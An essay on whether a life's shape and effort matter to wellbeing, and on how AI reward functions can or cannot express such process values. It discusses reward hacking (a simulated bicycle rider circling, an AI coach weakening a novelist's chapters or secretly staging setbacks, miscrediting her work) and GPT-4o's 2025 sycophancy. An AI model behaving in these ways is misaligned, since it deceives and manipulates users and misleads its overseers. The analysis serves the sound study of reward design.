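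Inzlicht and colleagues report that people are less willing to join a strenuous fundraiser when there is an obvious and effortless way to raise money for the same cause. They suggest that effort feels meaningless in such cases. But the purpose of a fundraiser is to raise money, whereas climbers choose to climb even though they know a helicopter could take them to the summit. A novelist may have either kind of motive. An AI that can write her book takes away her main reason to write if she mainly wanted the book to exist, but not if she wanted to find out whether she could write it herself.

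## Wellbeing as the shape of a whole life

On the effort view, a hard year of writing can be good for the novelist partly because it is hard. On the shape view, but not the additive view, what the year adds to her life also depends on whether she goes on to finish a book or gives up.

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters and a miserable old age. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life’s Shape*, quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who puts such lives into numbers by dividing each into five periods of twenty years:

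| Period | Rising life | Falling life |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 years | 10 | 90 |
| Second | 30 | 70 |
| Third | 50 | 50 |
| Fourth | 70 | 30 |
| Last | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 250 | 250 |

On the additive view, these lives are equally good, and the falling life would be better if it ended at 12 instead of 10. Velleman thinks most people would still prefer the rising life.

He also objects that the additive view treats a happy childhood like money in the bank, so that every good year raises the lowest total a life can end up with and every bad year lowers the highest. But nobody, he argues, reads the early chapters of a biography and thinks those years have already limited how well the life can turn out. In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) answer a similar argument by pointing to the trouble people take to give children a good childhood. That seems a fair reply, since a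 miserable childhood may be a permanent loss even in a life that later goes very well.

### Improvement or connection

There are two main explanations of why the rising life might be better. Joshua Glasgow argued in 2013 that gains in wellbeing are good in themselves and losses are bad in themselves. Suppose, using made-up weights, that each point gained from one period to the next adds an extra half point to the life's score, and each point lost subtracts half a point. The rising life then scores 250 + 40 = 290 and the falling life 250 − 40 = 210.

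Velleman thinks the connections between events matter too. He imagines two lives in which your first ten years of marriage are troubled. In the first, you divorce and immediately remarry happily. In the second, the troubles lead to a happier marriage with the same person. You are equally well off at every moment in both lives, so both improve by the same amount at the same time. But in the first you regard the bad years as wasted, and in the second as the foundation of your happiness. Velleman thinks the second life may well be better, and Glasgow's bonus for improvement can't explain why.

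A desire theorist might say that the divorce frustrates your old desire to make the first marriage work. Velleman replies by supposing that throughout the bad years you also longed, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, yet Velleman still prefers the ending in which your efforts pay off.

Only Velleman's explanation clearly supports a process view. Glasgow's bonus depends on someone's level of wellbeing at each time and the order of those levels, so a state view could include it. An AI could produce the whole bonus by making someone's life slightly more pleasant every year, even if she did nothing herself.

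Dorsey sides with Velleman on this point and treats a life's improvement over time as merely a sign of valuable connections, such as those that make up a successful long-term project. Dorsey compares two weekends. In the first, you have a great time on Friday, feel terrible on Saturday and recover slightly on Sunday. In the second, you start with a hangover from Thursday, feel slightly better on Saturday and have a great time on Sunday. The second weekend improves, but Dorsey sees no reason to think it is better. Dorsey makes the same point about careers. John Riggins, an American football player, peaked at 33, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. Each had a career that suited his sport, and McKeon's later peak doesn't seem to make his life better.

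Glasgow accepts that the improving weekend is better and offers his own example. One year begins with you lonely and unemployed and ends with you in love and happily employed, and another runs in reverse. The first year seems better, even though all the gains and losses are due to luck. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, replies that readers assume the person wanted love and work all along, so one year is a story of success and the other of failure.

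Kauppinen also discusses a harder case, suggested by Elizabeth Harman. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither has any influence on what happens. Kauppinen agrees that the first life seems preferable, and suggests that people who identify with a group may share in its successes and failures. This explanation works less well for a man who feels no tie to other gay people, yet his life also seems to go better if acceptance comes last. The case is some evidence that improvement matters even without effort or a project.

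*It's Not the Slope that Matters* offers a third explanation. It compares Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and ages backwards, with an imagined Button who ages normally. The normal Button's wellbeing is 2 in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and 20 in old age. The backwards Button has the same amounts in reverse, so each life adds up to 52. At any age, people would rather have the better things ahead of them and the bad things behind them, and this favours the normal Button. But they don't necessarily care about the slope. If the backwards Button's life began to improve halfway through, he would be delighted, although its shape would be a V. This explains well what people want while they are still living their lives, but it is less helpful if the rising life still seems better after both Buttons are dead.

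### Sequences and endings

Feldman, as a hedonist, doubts that the preference for rising lives reveals anything about wellbeing. As Kauppinen reports, Feldman suggests that people may add pleasure to the rising life without noticing, because they imagine the person enjoying the improvement. Or they may find the rising life more beautiful or fitting, which doesn't make it better for the person who lives it.

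Experiments show that people often prefer improvement, even when the events hardly form a story. In a 1993 study by George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, people who preferred a fancy French dinner to a Greek one chose when to have it. If they were getting only the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But if they were getting both dinners, a month apart, 57% wanted the French dinner second. William Ross and Itamar Simonson reported in 1991 that 73% of people thought losing $15 and then winning $85 would make them happier than the same events in reverse order.

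Neither experiment involves a long-term project, so the results fit Glasgow's view better than Velleman's. They also fit Feldman's suggestion, because someone who saves the French dinner for last can look forward to it longer, and a loss may spoil the pleasure of an earlier win. Ross and Simonson's participants were explicitly predicting how happy they would be.

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi studied how people judge whole lives in 2001. Participants read about a woman called Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly. In some versions she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than before. Participants rated the longer life as less desirable. The researchers called this the "James Dean effect", after the film star who died at 24. Whether Jen died at 30 or at 60 made very little difference to the ratings.

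Many of the people who prefer the shorter life would presumably take the extra five years if someone offered them, as Diener and colleagues recognized. So the ratings may be a poor guide to what is good for Jen. People seem to judge a life partly by its best times and its end, much as colonoscopy patients judged their procedures. This tendency would make them prefer Temkin's rising life, which ends at 90, whether or not improvement has any value. It wouldn't explain Velleman's preference between the two marriages, because those lives have equally good peaks and endings. The marriages are therefore better evidence for the shape view than the usual introductory examples of rising and falling lives.

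### A formula for a good story

Velleman gives examples of good and bad life stories but no general theory of what makes a story good for the person living it. Kauppinen proposes one. Stories are about people pursuing goals, so Kauppinen values each event by its role in such a pursuit:

narrative value of an event = contribution to the person's goals × worth of those goals × how far the person deserves success

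Someone deserves success, in this sense, to the extent that she brings it about by using her abilities as an agent, such as intelligence and self-control. Moral merit doesn't count, nor does effort that accomplishes nothing. An event can contribute to a goal the person has now or one she adopts later, and its contribution is negative if it hinders the goal.

Kauppinen's example is two rice farmers who both need enough to eat for the winter. One works day and night on his paddy. The other leaves out a sack of grain and goes off to enjoy himself. Ducks happen to spread the grain, a neighbour's cows fertilize it, and rain waters both fields. Suppose the two harvests are equal, the worth of having enough to eat is 5, and the farmers' desert is 0.8 and 0.1. (Kauppinen gives no numbers.)

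| Event | Contribution | Worth | Desert | Narrative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer plants and tends his rice | 7 | 5 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Rain falls on his field | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 12 |
| **First farmer's total** | 10 | | | **40** |
| Second farmer leaves out the grain | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ducks and cows do most of the work | 6 | 5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Rain falls on his field | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
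| **Second farmer's total** | 10 | | | **5** |

The farmers will eat equally well, but the harvest adds eight times as much to the first farmer's story. Even the rain is worth more to him, because it saves a crop he has worked for. If locusts destroyed the crop, with a contribution of −10, that would take 40 points from his story and only 5 from his neighbour's.

The contributions add up to 10 for each farmer, and a limit like this seems necessary. Velleman points out that if a means had value beyond that of its end, people would have a reason to pursue their ends in the most roundabout way possible. Without a limit, a farmer could improve his life story by growing the same rice in twice as many steps. Kauppinen doesn't provide a way to measure contributions, and offers the formula only as a rough guide for comparing options.

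The formula also applies to Simon Keller's example of two writers, Bill and Steve, who both set out to publish a novel. Bill succeeds, which raises his self-esteem and brings him public attention. Steve never finishes his book, but he wins the lottery, gets the same benefits and forgets about writing. Keller thinks Bill's life is better. Steve's work on the novel scores nothing on Kauppinen's formula because it didn't contribute to his goal. If both men really wanted fame, they both reached their goal, but Bill deserved it more. A novelist would similarly get little credit under the formula for a book that an AI wrote for her, or for a triumph that an AI had secretly arranged.

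Connie Rosati, in the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good*, doubts that talk of stories adds anything to an account of wellbeing. A pianist's success may "mean" that her years of practice were not wasted, but a theory that values achievement can already explain why this is good for her. This is a serious objection to Kauppinen, since all three parts of his formula concern the pursuit of goals.

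Kauppinen's best answer is that effort toward one goal can help someone achieve a different one. Someone may fail at one thing after another and then succeed as a cook, partly because of what she learned from failing. She never achieved her earlier goals, so a view that counts only achieved goals leaves out the work she put into them. Kauppinen's formula includes that work because it contributed to a goal she adopted later.

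Even then, the value might not come from making up for the past. Dunkle (2021) argues in *Growth and the Shape of a Life* that rising lives seem better because they reveal growth, and that redeeming past hardship has no value of its own. On this view, a divorce that made you a much better spouse might improve your life as much as saving the marriage would. Clark also argues against making narrative central to the value of a life's shape in *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life*. A process theorist could accept either account, since growth happens over time and partly through what a person does.

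### Whether the moments can still add up

If connections matter, the value of a life seems to be more than the sum of its moments. Velleman draws this conclusion because he thinks momentary wellbeing depends only on what is true at the moment. He holds that people have two separate interests, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life. No system of weights can convert the first into the second, and some bad turns in a life may be too bad for any amount of earlier happiness to offset.

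Dorsey rejects Velleman's assumption about moments. Suppose someone wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and, by a fluke, wins the Heisman Trophy, an award for the year's best college football player. That moment would be less good for him than for a player who had trained for years. If the past can affect how good a moment is, then momentary wellbeing can include the moment's connections to the past, and the value of a life can still be the sum of the values of its moments.

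Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, replies that in this example a moment's value depends only on earlier events. On the shape view, later events matter too, since a hard childhood is supposed to count for less if it leads to success. To keep treating a life's value as a sum, Dorsey has to say that later events change how well off a person was earlier. Brown imagines that the athlete who earned the trophy behaves so badly at a party a year later that he loses all his friends. He might then turn out to have been faring much worse than he seemed when he received the trophy. Brown finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that nobody could know how well anyone was doing until that person's life was over.

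Velleman has the same doubt. If a deprived child grows up to achieve her ambitions, people may say that her adult life made up for her childhood, but not that her childhood wasn't so bad after all.

Dorsey and Kauppinen both accept that later events can have this effect, which doesn't require changing the past. If you promise in the morning to come to dinner and then stay at home, staying at home makes the morning's promise a broken one. Kauppinen also cites Jeff McMahan's objection that Velleman's position is unstable. Velleman allows later events to change the value of a decade, and it is hard to see why a moment should be different, since it is only a much shorter period.

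Brown's other objection concerns the numbers in the original example. Suppose Temkin's figures leave out the value of connections. Once Dorsey adds it, the rising life has a higher total, so the two lives no longer have equal totals. If the figures already include that value, the additive view implies that the lives are equally good, which is what the example was supposed to make people doubt. Dorsey could say that the figures are equal only before the value of connections is added. Brown accepts that this is consistent, but points out that an example that assumes Dorsey's theory can't also be evidence for it.

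Hersch and Weltman try to treat a life's wellbeing as the sum of the wellbeing at each moment, without letting later events change how good earlier moments were. They divide wellbeing at a moment into three parts. The first is whatever is good about the moment taken alone, such as pleasure. The second depends on what is already true of the person's past, and the third on what she expects, or could reasonably expect, of the future. Suppose an actor called Val works in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. Winning is better for Val because of those years, but it doesn't make the years better.

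Hersch and Weltman hold that an athlete's painful training is good for her to the extent that she can expect it to help her win, whether or not she does. They compare it to a sensible investment, which is still sensible if it loses money through bad luck. This seems right about whether the training was wise, but that is a separate question from whether it was good for her. Suppose two novelists work equally hard with equally good prospects, and then a fire destroys one manuscript. Hersch and Weltman can say that the luckier writer benefits when her book appears and in the years that follow, but not that the years of work were worth any less to the writer who lost her manuscript.

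Hersch and Weltman's view has a similar result when the person dies first. In Dorsey's example, a physicist called Albert dies just before completing his life's research, and a student he trained completes it. On their view, Albert's reasonable hope that this would happen can count toward his wellbeing. But they accept that Albert's life would have been no worse if a freak accident had stopped the student.

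Dorsey thinks it matters little whether the value of connections belongs to moments or only to whole lives, because either version can rank lives in the same order. But if connections matter at all, a complete record of how someone felt at each moment would not be enough to work out how well her life went. We would also need to know what she was trying to do and what became of it.

### Living a story and telling one

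The philosopher Galen Strawson says he doesn't think of his life as a story, and he denies that everyone does or should. Kauppinen can accept both claims, because his formula concerns what happens in a life, not what anyone says about it. A woman who never thinks about her past may still have spent thirty years building a school. Strawson's claims are a greater problem for anyone who thinks a good life requires a story. A life lived from day to day, with good friends and few long-term goals, would have little narrative value on Kauppinen's formula, but it could still be a good life because he treats narrative value as one kind of value among others.

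Rosati thinks telling stories about one's life can be good in a different way. A person's story about herself can support her sense of worth and help her keep going, especially after a failure. In a published comment on Rosati's essay, one reader objected that the right response to bad circumstances is to try to change them. Some victims of domestic abuse, for example, come to believe they deserve it. That story may help them make sense of their lives, but it is false and harms them.

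Rogers, Chicas and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life*, tested the effects of seeing one's life as a hero's journey, in which a change of circumstances sends someone on a quest. She finds allies, overcomes a challenge, grows as a person and leaves a legacy. In a survey of 592 Americans, people who saw their own lives this way found them more meaningful. The relationship was strong (a correlation of 0.74), but the questionnaires used to measure the two overlap. One has an item about whether "my life has a clear objective", and the other has an item about having goals that keep you going. After the researchers allowed for nine related traits, such as grit and openness to experience, the figure fell to 0.42.

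The researchers also looked for the hero's journey in interviews with fewer than 60 adults. People whose stories resembled it more closely tended to be flourishing more, even after the researchers controlled for redemption, meaning how often the stories turned from bad to good. Once they controlled for the hero's journey, redemption was no longer a statistically significant predictor of flourishing. With so few people, that isn't good evidence that redemption is unimportant.

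In an experiment with 381 people, one group answered questions about each part of the journey and then described how they might see themselves as "a hero on an epic journey". The others described ordinary things such as objects in their homes. Afterwards, the first group rated their lives as more meaningful at that moment (5.14 against 4.83 on average), a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some of it may have come from thinking about friends and personal growth instead of household objects, although Rogers and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that connecting the parts into a story also helps.

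The session took about 15 minutes and didn't change anyone's past. An AI could ask the novelist the same questions about a book she had abandoned, and she might well feel better about it. On Kauppinen's account, her work on the book would be worth no more to her than before, unless feeling better led her to finish it or use what she had learned.

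## What a reward function can express

Building a system to maximize a number does not commit its designer to a state view, in which the aim is to reach good end states. Such a system could still serve the value of a life, even if that value depends on what the person was trying to do and what became of it. But the simplest and most common rewards come close to a state view unless the designer is careful about what they depend on.

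### Rewards on states, actions and trajectories

A state reward assigns a number to each state of the world, such as 10 for a state in which a novelist's manuscript is finished. An action reward also depends on what the AI does in that state, so it could be lower for typing a chapter than for commenting on one. A trajectory reward assigns a number to the whole sequence of states and actions. "Actions" here means only the AI's actions. The novelist's actions are part of the AI's environment and affect the reward only if the description of the state includes them.

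Researchers call state and action rewards "Markov" because they depend only on the latest step. The system adds them up, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an AI receives a reward of 10 when the novel is finished, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per month. If the AI coaches the novelist for three years, the reward is worth about 7 at the start (0.99³⁶ × 10). If the AI writes the book today, the reward is worth the full 10. Discounting gives the AI a reason to write the book itself, even if the designer meant to be neutral about who writes it.

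Without the discount, coaching the novelist only ties with writing the book for them. Suppose the book has three chapters and the state is the number of finished chapters. Whether the novelist or the AI writes them, the state goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, so every state reward gives the two cases the same score. An action reward could penalize the AI for typing, but the AI might then avoid the penalty by hiring a ghostwriter.

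If the state also records how many chapters she wrote, the final state is (3, 3) when she writes the book and (3, 0) when the AI delivers it. A state reward can then give 10 to the first and 2 to the second, and the rest of the learning method can stay the same.

Robots need such records for much simpler jobs. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a robot on a grid earns a reward of 1 for going to a coffee machine and then to an office. The robot's position alone can't determine the reward, because a robot in the office may or may not have been to the coffee machine. One solution is a "reward machine", which tracks the stage of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work.

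Recording everything would be impractical because the number of possible histories grows with every step. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest sufficient record. Two histories can share an entry if they lead to the same present state, each future plan is equally good after either one, and they remain equivalent whatever happens next. The novelist's record would have to include whether she wrote chapter one, but it could leave out whether she wrote it on a Tuesday or a Wednesday.

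### When the reward hypothesis holds

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. They consider preferences between histories, and between gambles whose prizes are histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

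- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

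Preferences that meet these conditions give each history h a utility, u(h). The designer can then define the reward for each new event as the utility it adds:

reward for event t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When the system adds up these rewards, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the utility of the whole history minus a constant for the starting point. A designer could therefore reward an AI according to the shape of the novelist's life, if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues add that such a reward may be impossible to compute in practice, because it can require a complete memory of the history.

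This sum doesn't settle whether later success changes how well off someone was earlier. If finishing the novel redeems ten hard years, the formula adds the whole improvement when she finishes, but that timing is only an accounting convention. Dorsey and Velleman could both accept the total.

A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If an event t comes before either of two futures, A and B, then

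u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that can depend on the event. An earlier event can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if all five conditions hold.

The shape view violates the fifth condition. Keller describes two writers, one of whom publishes his novel while the other gives up and wins the lottery. If publication and the lottery would be equally good for someone who had never tried to write, then u(A) = u(B), the right-hand side is zero, and the two must also be equally good after years of drafting. But on the shape view, publication is now better because it makes the earlier effort successful. Adding the years of drafting to the state solves the problem, since publishing a book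 after years of work then counts as a different event from publishing one without them.

Some process theorists might instead reject one of the other four conditions, such as completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Someone may think that neither a life spent writing nor a life spent raising children is better, but that the two aren't equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par" and holds that they can still be compared. This person's preferences violate completeness, so they can't be represented by giving each life a single number. An AI trained on a single number would still choose between the lives.

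*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner to show that giving up continuity, while keeping the other conditions, leads to a ranked list of numbers. The system compares the first numbers, and compares the second only if the first are equal. The motivation is safety, where one outcome may be so bad that no benefit justifies any chance of it.

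A designer could similarly rank plans first by their risk of deceiving the novelist and then by the quality of her book. But then a plan with a 0.9% risk would beat one with a 1% risk, however much worse the book was. Since two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, the quality of the book would hardly ever matter.

### Tasks that ordinary rewards miss

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express unless the designer changes the state. One such task is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, with any direction allowed, when the state includes only the robot's position.

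A variation on another of their examples shows why such tasks fail. An AI coach meets the novelist on Monday and Thursday, and the state is the day of the week. The coach should praise her draft at one meeting and criticize it at the other, in either order. Suppose praise earns a reward of p on Monday and P on Thursday, while criticism earns c on Monday and C on Thursday.

| Plan | Acceptable? | Total reward |
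|---|---|---|
| Praise, then criticism | Yes | p + C |
| Criticism, then praise | Yes | c + P |
| Praise twice | No | p + P |
| Criticism twice | No | c + C |

Together, the totals for the two acceptable plans add up to p + c + P + C, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable plans. The designer therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones. This becomes possible if the state on Thursday includes what the coach did on Monday.

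Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each state) for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

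*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three broader classes of task that Markov rewards mostly can't express. In the first, an AI has several goals, and the paper proves that a single Markov reward can combine them only as a weighted sum. Suppose the AI should raise whichever is lower, the novelist's total enjoyment or her total progress in skill. The best next lesson then depends on which total is lower so far, and therefore on her past lessons.

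A designer might also want to avoid risk, preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that has an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble earns 5.5 on average. The usual way to represent this preference is to make each extra unit of the total count for less, but under ordinary discounting no Markov reward can do that in general.

The third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what could happen. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. A designer who values activity might want the novelist always to be able to finish her book without the AI. If the designer understands the environment completely, an ordinary reward can express this, because the designer can list the states from which the novelist could still finish. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment,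 and compiling the list would take detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is meant to make unnecessary.

These limits depend on the demanding standard that the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the designer wants one particular policy, and that policy acts only on the current state, some Markov reward always makes it the best. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward's ranking of imperfect policies matters.

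In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven ways of specifying goals. Several can express more than a Markov reward, including logical formulas about the order of events and short programs that compute rewards. Abel and Ho also point out that Markov rewards make planning and learning easy to compute. Designers may use them for this convenience, without believing that the past is unimportant.

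### Paying for progress

A designer who thinks the good lies in growth might pay the AI for the novelist's progress instead of her level. Suppose her skill over four months is 2, 5, 4 and 7. The monthly changes are +3, −1 and +3, which add up to 5. That is also her final level minus her first. Writing Φ for the level in each state, the general result is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

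If the AI is rewarded only for the novelist's progress, the levels between her start and her finish cancel out when the rewards are added up. The AI can't change where she started, so its total reward depends only on where she ends up, even though the designer meant to reward a process.

The bonus for improvement that Glasgow defends depends only on where a life starts and ends if losses reduce it as much as equal gains increase it. A life that starts at 10, collapses twice and ends at 90 then gets the same bonus as one that rises steadily from 10 to 90.

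The same cancellation is useful when progress pay is an addition to some other reward. Developers often add small rewards along the way, known as reward shaping, because a system that gets nothing until it succeeds may take very long to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. With discounting, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must be

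F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, the discounted total of these extra rewards is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy and so can't change their ranking. Klassen (2016) explains in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that without discounting, the result also requires every policy to finish in the same end state.

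Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change which behaviour is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. But their guarantee covers only the best behaviour, which a system may not learn. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler extra rewards without the guarantee.

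Problems start when a designer rewards gains but doesn't penalise losses. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance and to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the part that led away.

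Klassen gives a smaller version with numbers. A rider moves along a row of four positions, and each move has a reward of -1. A final move from the last position reaches the goal and earns 100. The designer then adds 3 for every move towards the last position. A corrected version also subtracts 3 for every move back.

| Route | No extra reward | Paid for gains only | Charged for losses too |
|---|---|---|---|
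| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move forward and back first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| A hundred such detours first | −103 | 206 | −94 |

When the reward counts only gains, each detour adds 1 point, so the rider scores highest by never reaching the goal. When the reward also subtracts losses, every route scores exactly 9 points more than it did originally, so going straight to the goal is best again.

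Abel and Ho illustrate the same mistake with a marathon runner who wants to beat the previous day's time but doesn't mind getting slower. Her best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again. People's moods also seem to respond to progress, but this runner would have a reason to get slower on purpose.

An AI rewarded only for gains would have the same reason to arrange setbacks for the novelist. If it were rewarded whenever she repaired a weak chapter, it could weaken chapters so that she could repair them. An equal penalty for losses would remove this incentive, but it would also leave the AI no reason to care how she improved. A reward that takes the past into account can avoid both problems. For example, the AI could be rewarded only when her skill passes its previous best, so that repairing damage earns nothing. The designer can then add a separate reward for chapters she wrote, provided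 the AI didn't create the need for them.

### Outcomes that include how they came about

Economists met a similar problem in describing human choices. In 1997, Amartya Sen distinguished a "culmination outcome", which is only the final result, from a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how it came about and who chose it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party wants the most comfortable chair and is delighted if the host leads her to it, but she won't rush to take it herself. Her preferences look inconsistent if outcomes only describe who ends up in which chair, but they are consistent if being given the chair and grabbing it are different outcomes. A state reward that covers only the finished manuscript similarly leaves out how the manuscript came about and who made the choices behind it.

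*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) takes a similar approach to preferences that depend on what would have happened otherwise. The paper proves that these preferences can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if each outcome includes what would have happened under the alternatives as well as what did happen. Critics had argued that such preferences violate the conditions and could lead to absurd decisions.

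Philosophers have taken this strategy much further. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that any plausible moral theory can be recast as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, if outcomes include enough detail. For instance, a rule against lying becomes a ranking in which outcomes that contain one's own lies are worse. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that the recasting has limits. Some theories tell each person to keep her own promises even when breaking one would prevent two other people from breaking theirs, and no single ranking of outcomes shared by everyone can produce that result.

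This limit matters less to an AI designer, who can penalize only the AI's own lies. But the penalties are added up, so at −1 per lie, the AI should lie to the novelist today if that prevents it from telling two lies tomorrow. A designer who wants it to refuse would need a different reward.

A more basic objection is that recasting makes maximization trivial. If outcomes can include any detail, almost any behaviour maximizes something. A designer could give a reward of 1 to an AI that does exactly what some rule requires and 0 to any other, but this reward would not explain why anyone should follow the rule. The objection is right about explanation. A reward that favours the novelist doing her own writing is no evidence that doing it is good for her, and a state theorist could build the same reward for a customer who happened to want it.

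Recasting a process reward as a state reward does not turn a process view of value into a state view. In computing, a state can include any information about the past, such as who wrote each chapter. On a state view of wellbeing, how a condition came about makes no difference. A reward for the state "she has a book that she wrote herself" is therefore a state reward in the technical sense, but it expresses a process view of value.

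The designer has to decide which facts about the past to record and how much they matter, because the mathematics doesn't determine either. For the novelist, each addition to the record can change which kind of help scores best. The table assumes no discounting except where noted, and it assumes that a book she wrote herself and setbacks she overcame score higher.

| What the reward depends on | What scores best |
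|---|---|
| Only how satisfied she feels | Whatever pleases her most, possibly a perfect illusion |
| Only whether the book exists | All ways of producing it tie (with discounting, the AI writes it) |
| Also who wrote it | Coaching, with or without secretly staged setbacks |
| Also which setbacks she overcame | Coaching with staged setbacks |
| Also who caused the setbacks | Honest coaching, if staged setbacks earn nothing |

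The later rows need information that is harder to get. A manuscript doesn't show who wrote it, let alone who arranged the writer's bad luck along the way. If the AI keeps the record, it may find it easier to credit her with a chapter she didn't write than to help her write one.

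## What current AI systems are trained and tested to produce

A reward that favours the novelist's own writing requires a record of what she did. Companies that build chatbots mostly record other things, such as whether a response was correct and whether people liked it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it to imitate good responses. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers rate them using several reward signals and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. A chatbot's objective is therefore a weighted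 mixture of signals that isn't based on any single theory of wellbeing.

Developers also decide which version of a model to release partly by looking at signals that may never enter the reward. The table covers signals used in the reward and signals used in release decisions.

| Signal | What it records | When | What it misses about the novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Just after a response | Whether the advice improved her book |
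| Preference models | Which of two responses people prefer | When they compare the two | What each response would have led her to do |
| Engagement and retention | Time spent, and whether she returns | Over days or months | Whether she returns to learn or because she can't write alone |
| Automatic checks | Whether the finished work passes | When the AI stops | Who did the work |
| Written specifications | Whether a response follows the rules | When someone grades it | What happened to her afterwards |

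### Ratings and learned preferences

A thumbs-up shows that someone approved of a response shortly after reading it. Using it to measure wellbeing would fit a crude view that only present satisfaction matters. Hedonists don't hold that view, because they also count future feelings.

Developers can also train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people will prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and the preference model learns to give each response a score, r. In the usual version, the scores of responses A and B are related to people's choices like this:

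probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses with high scores.

Laukkonen and colleagues point out that this method doesn't favour one system of values over another. If raters chose whichever response would teach the novelist more, the scores would reflect learning. But a rater, who may not be the novelist, can only guess which of two comments on her chapter would make her a better writer by next year. In practice, a preference model therefore comes closest to a desire-satisfaction view, except that the desires may be someone else's and concern a single response.

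### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

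OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

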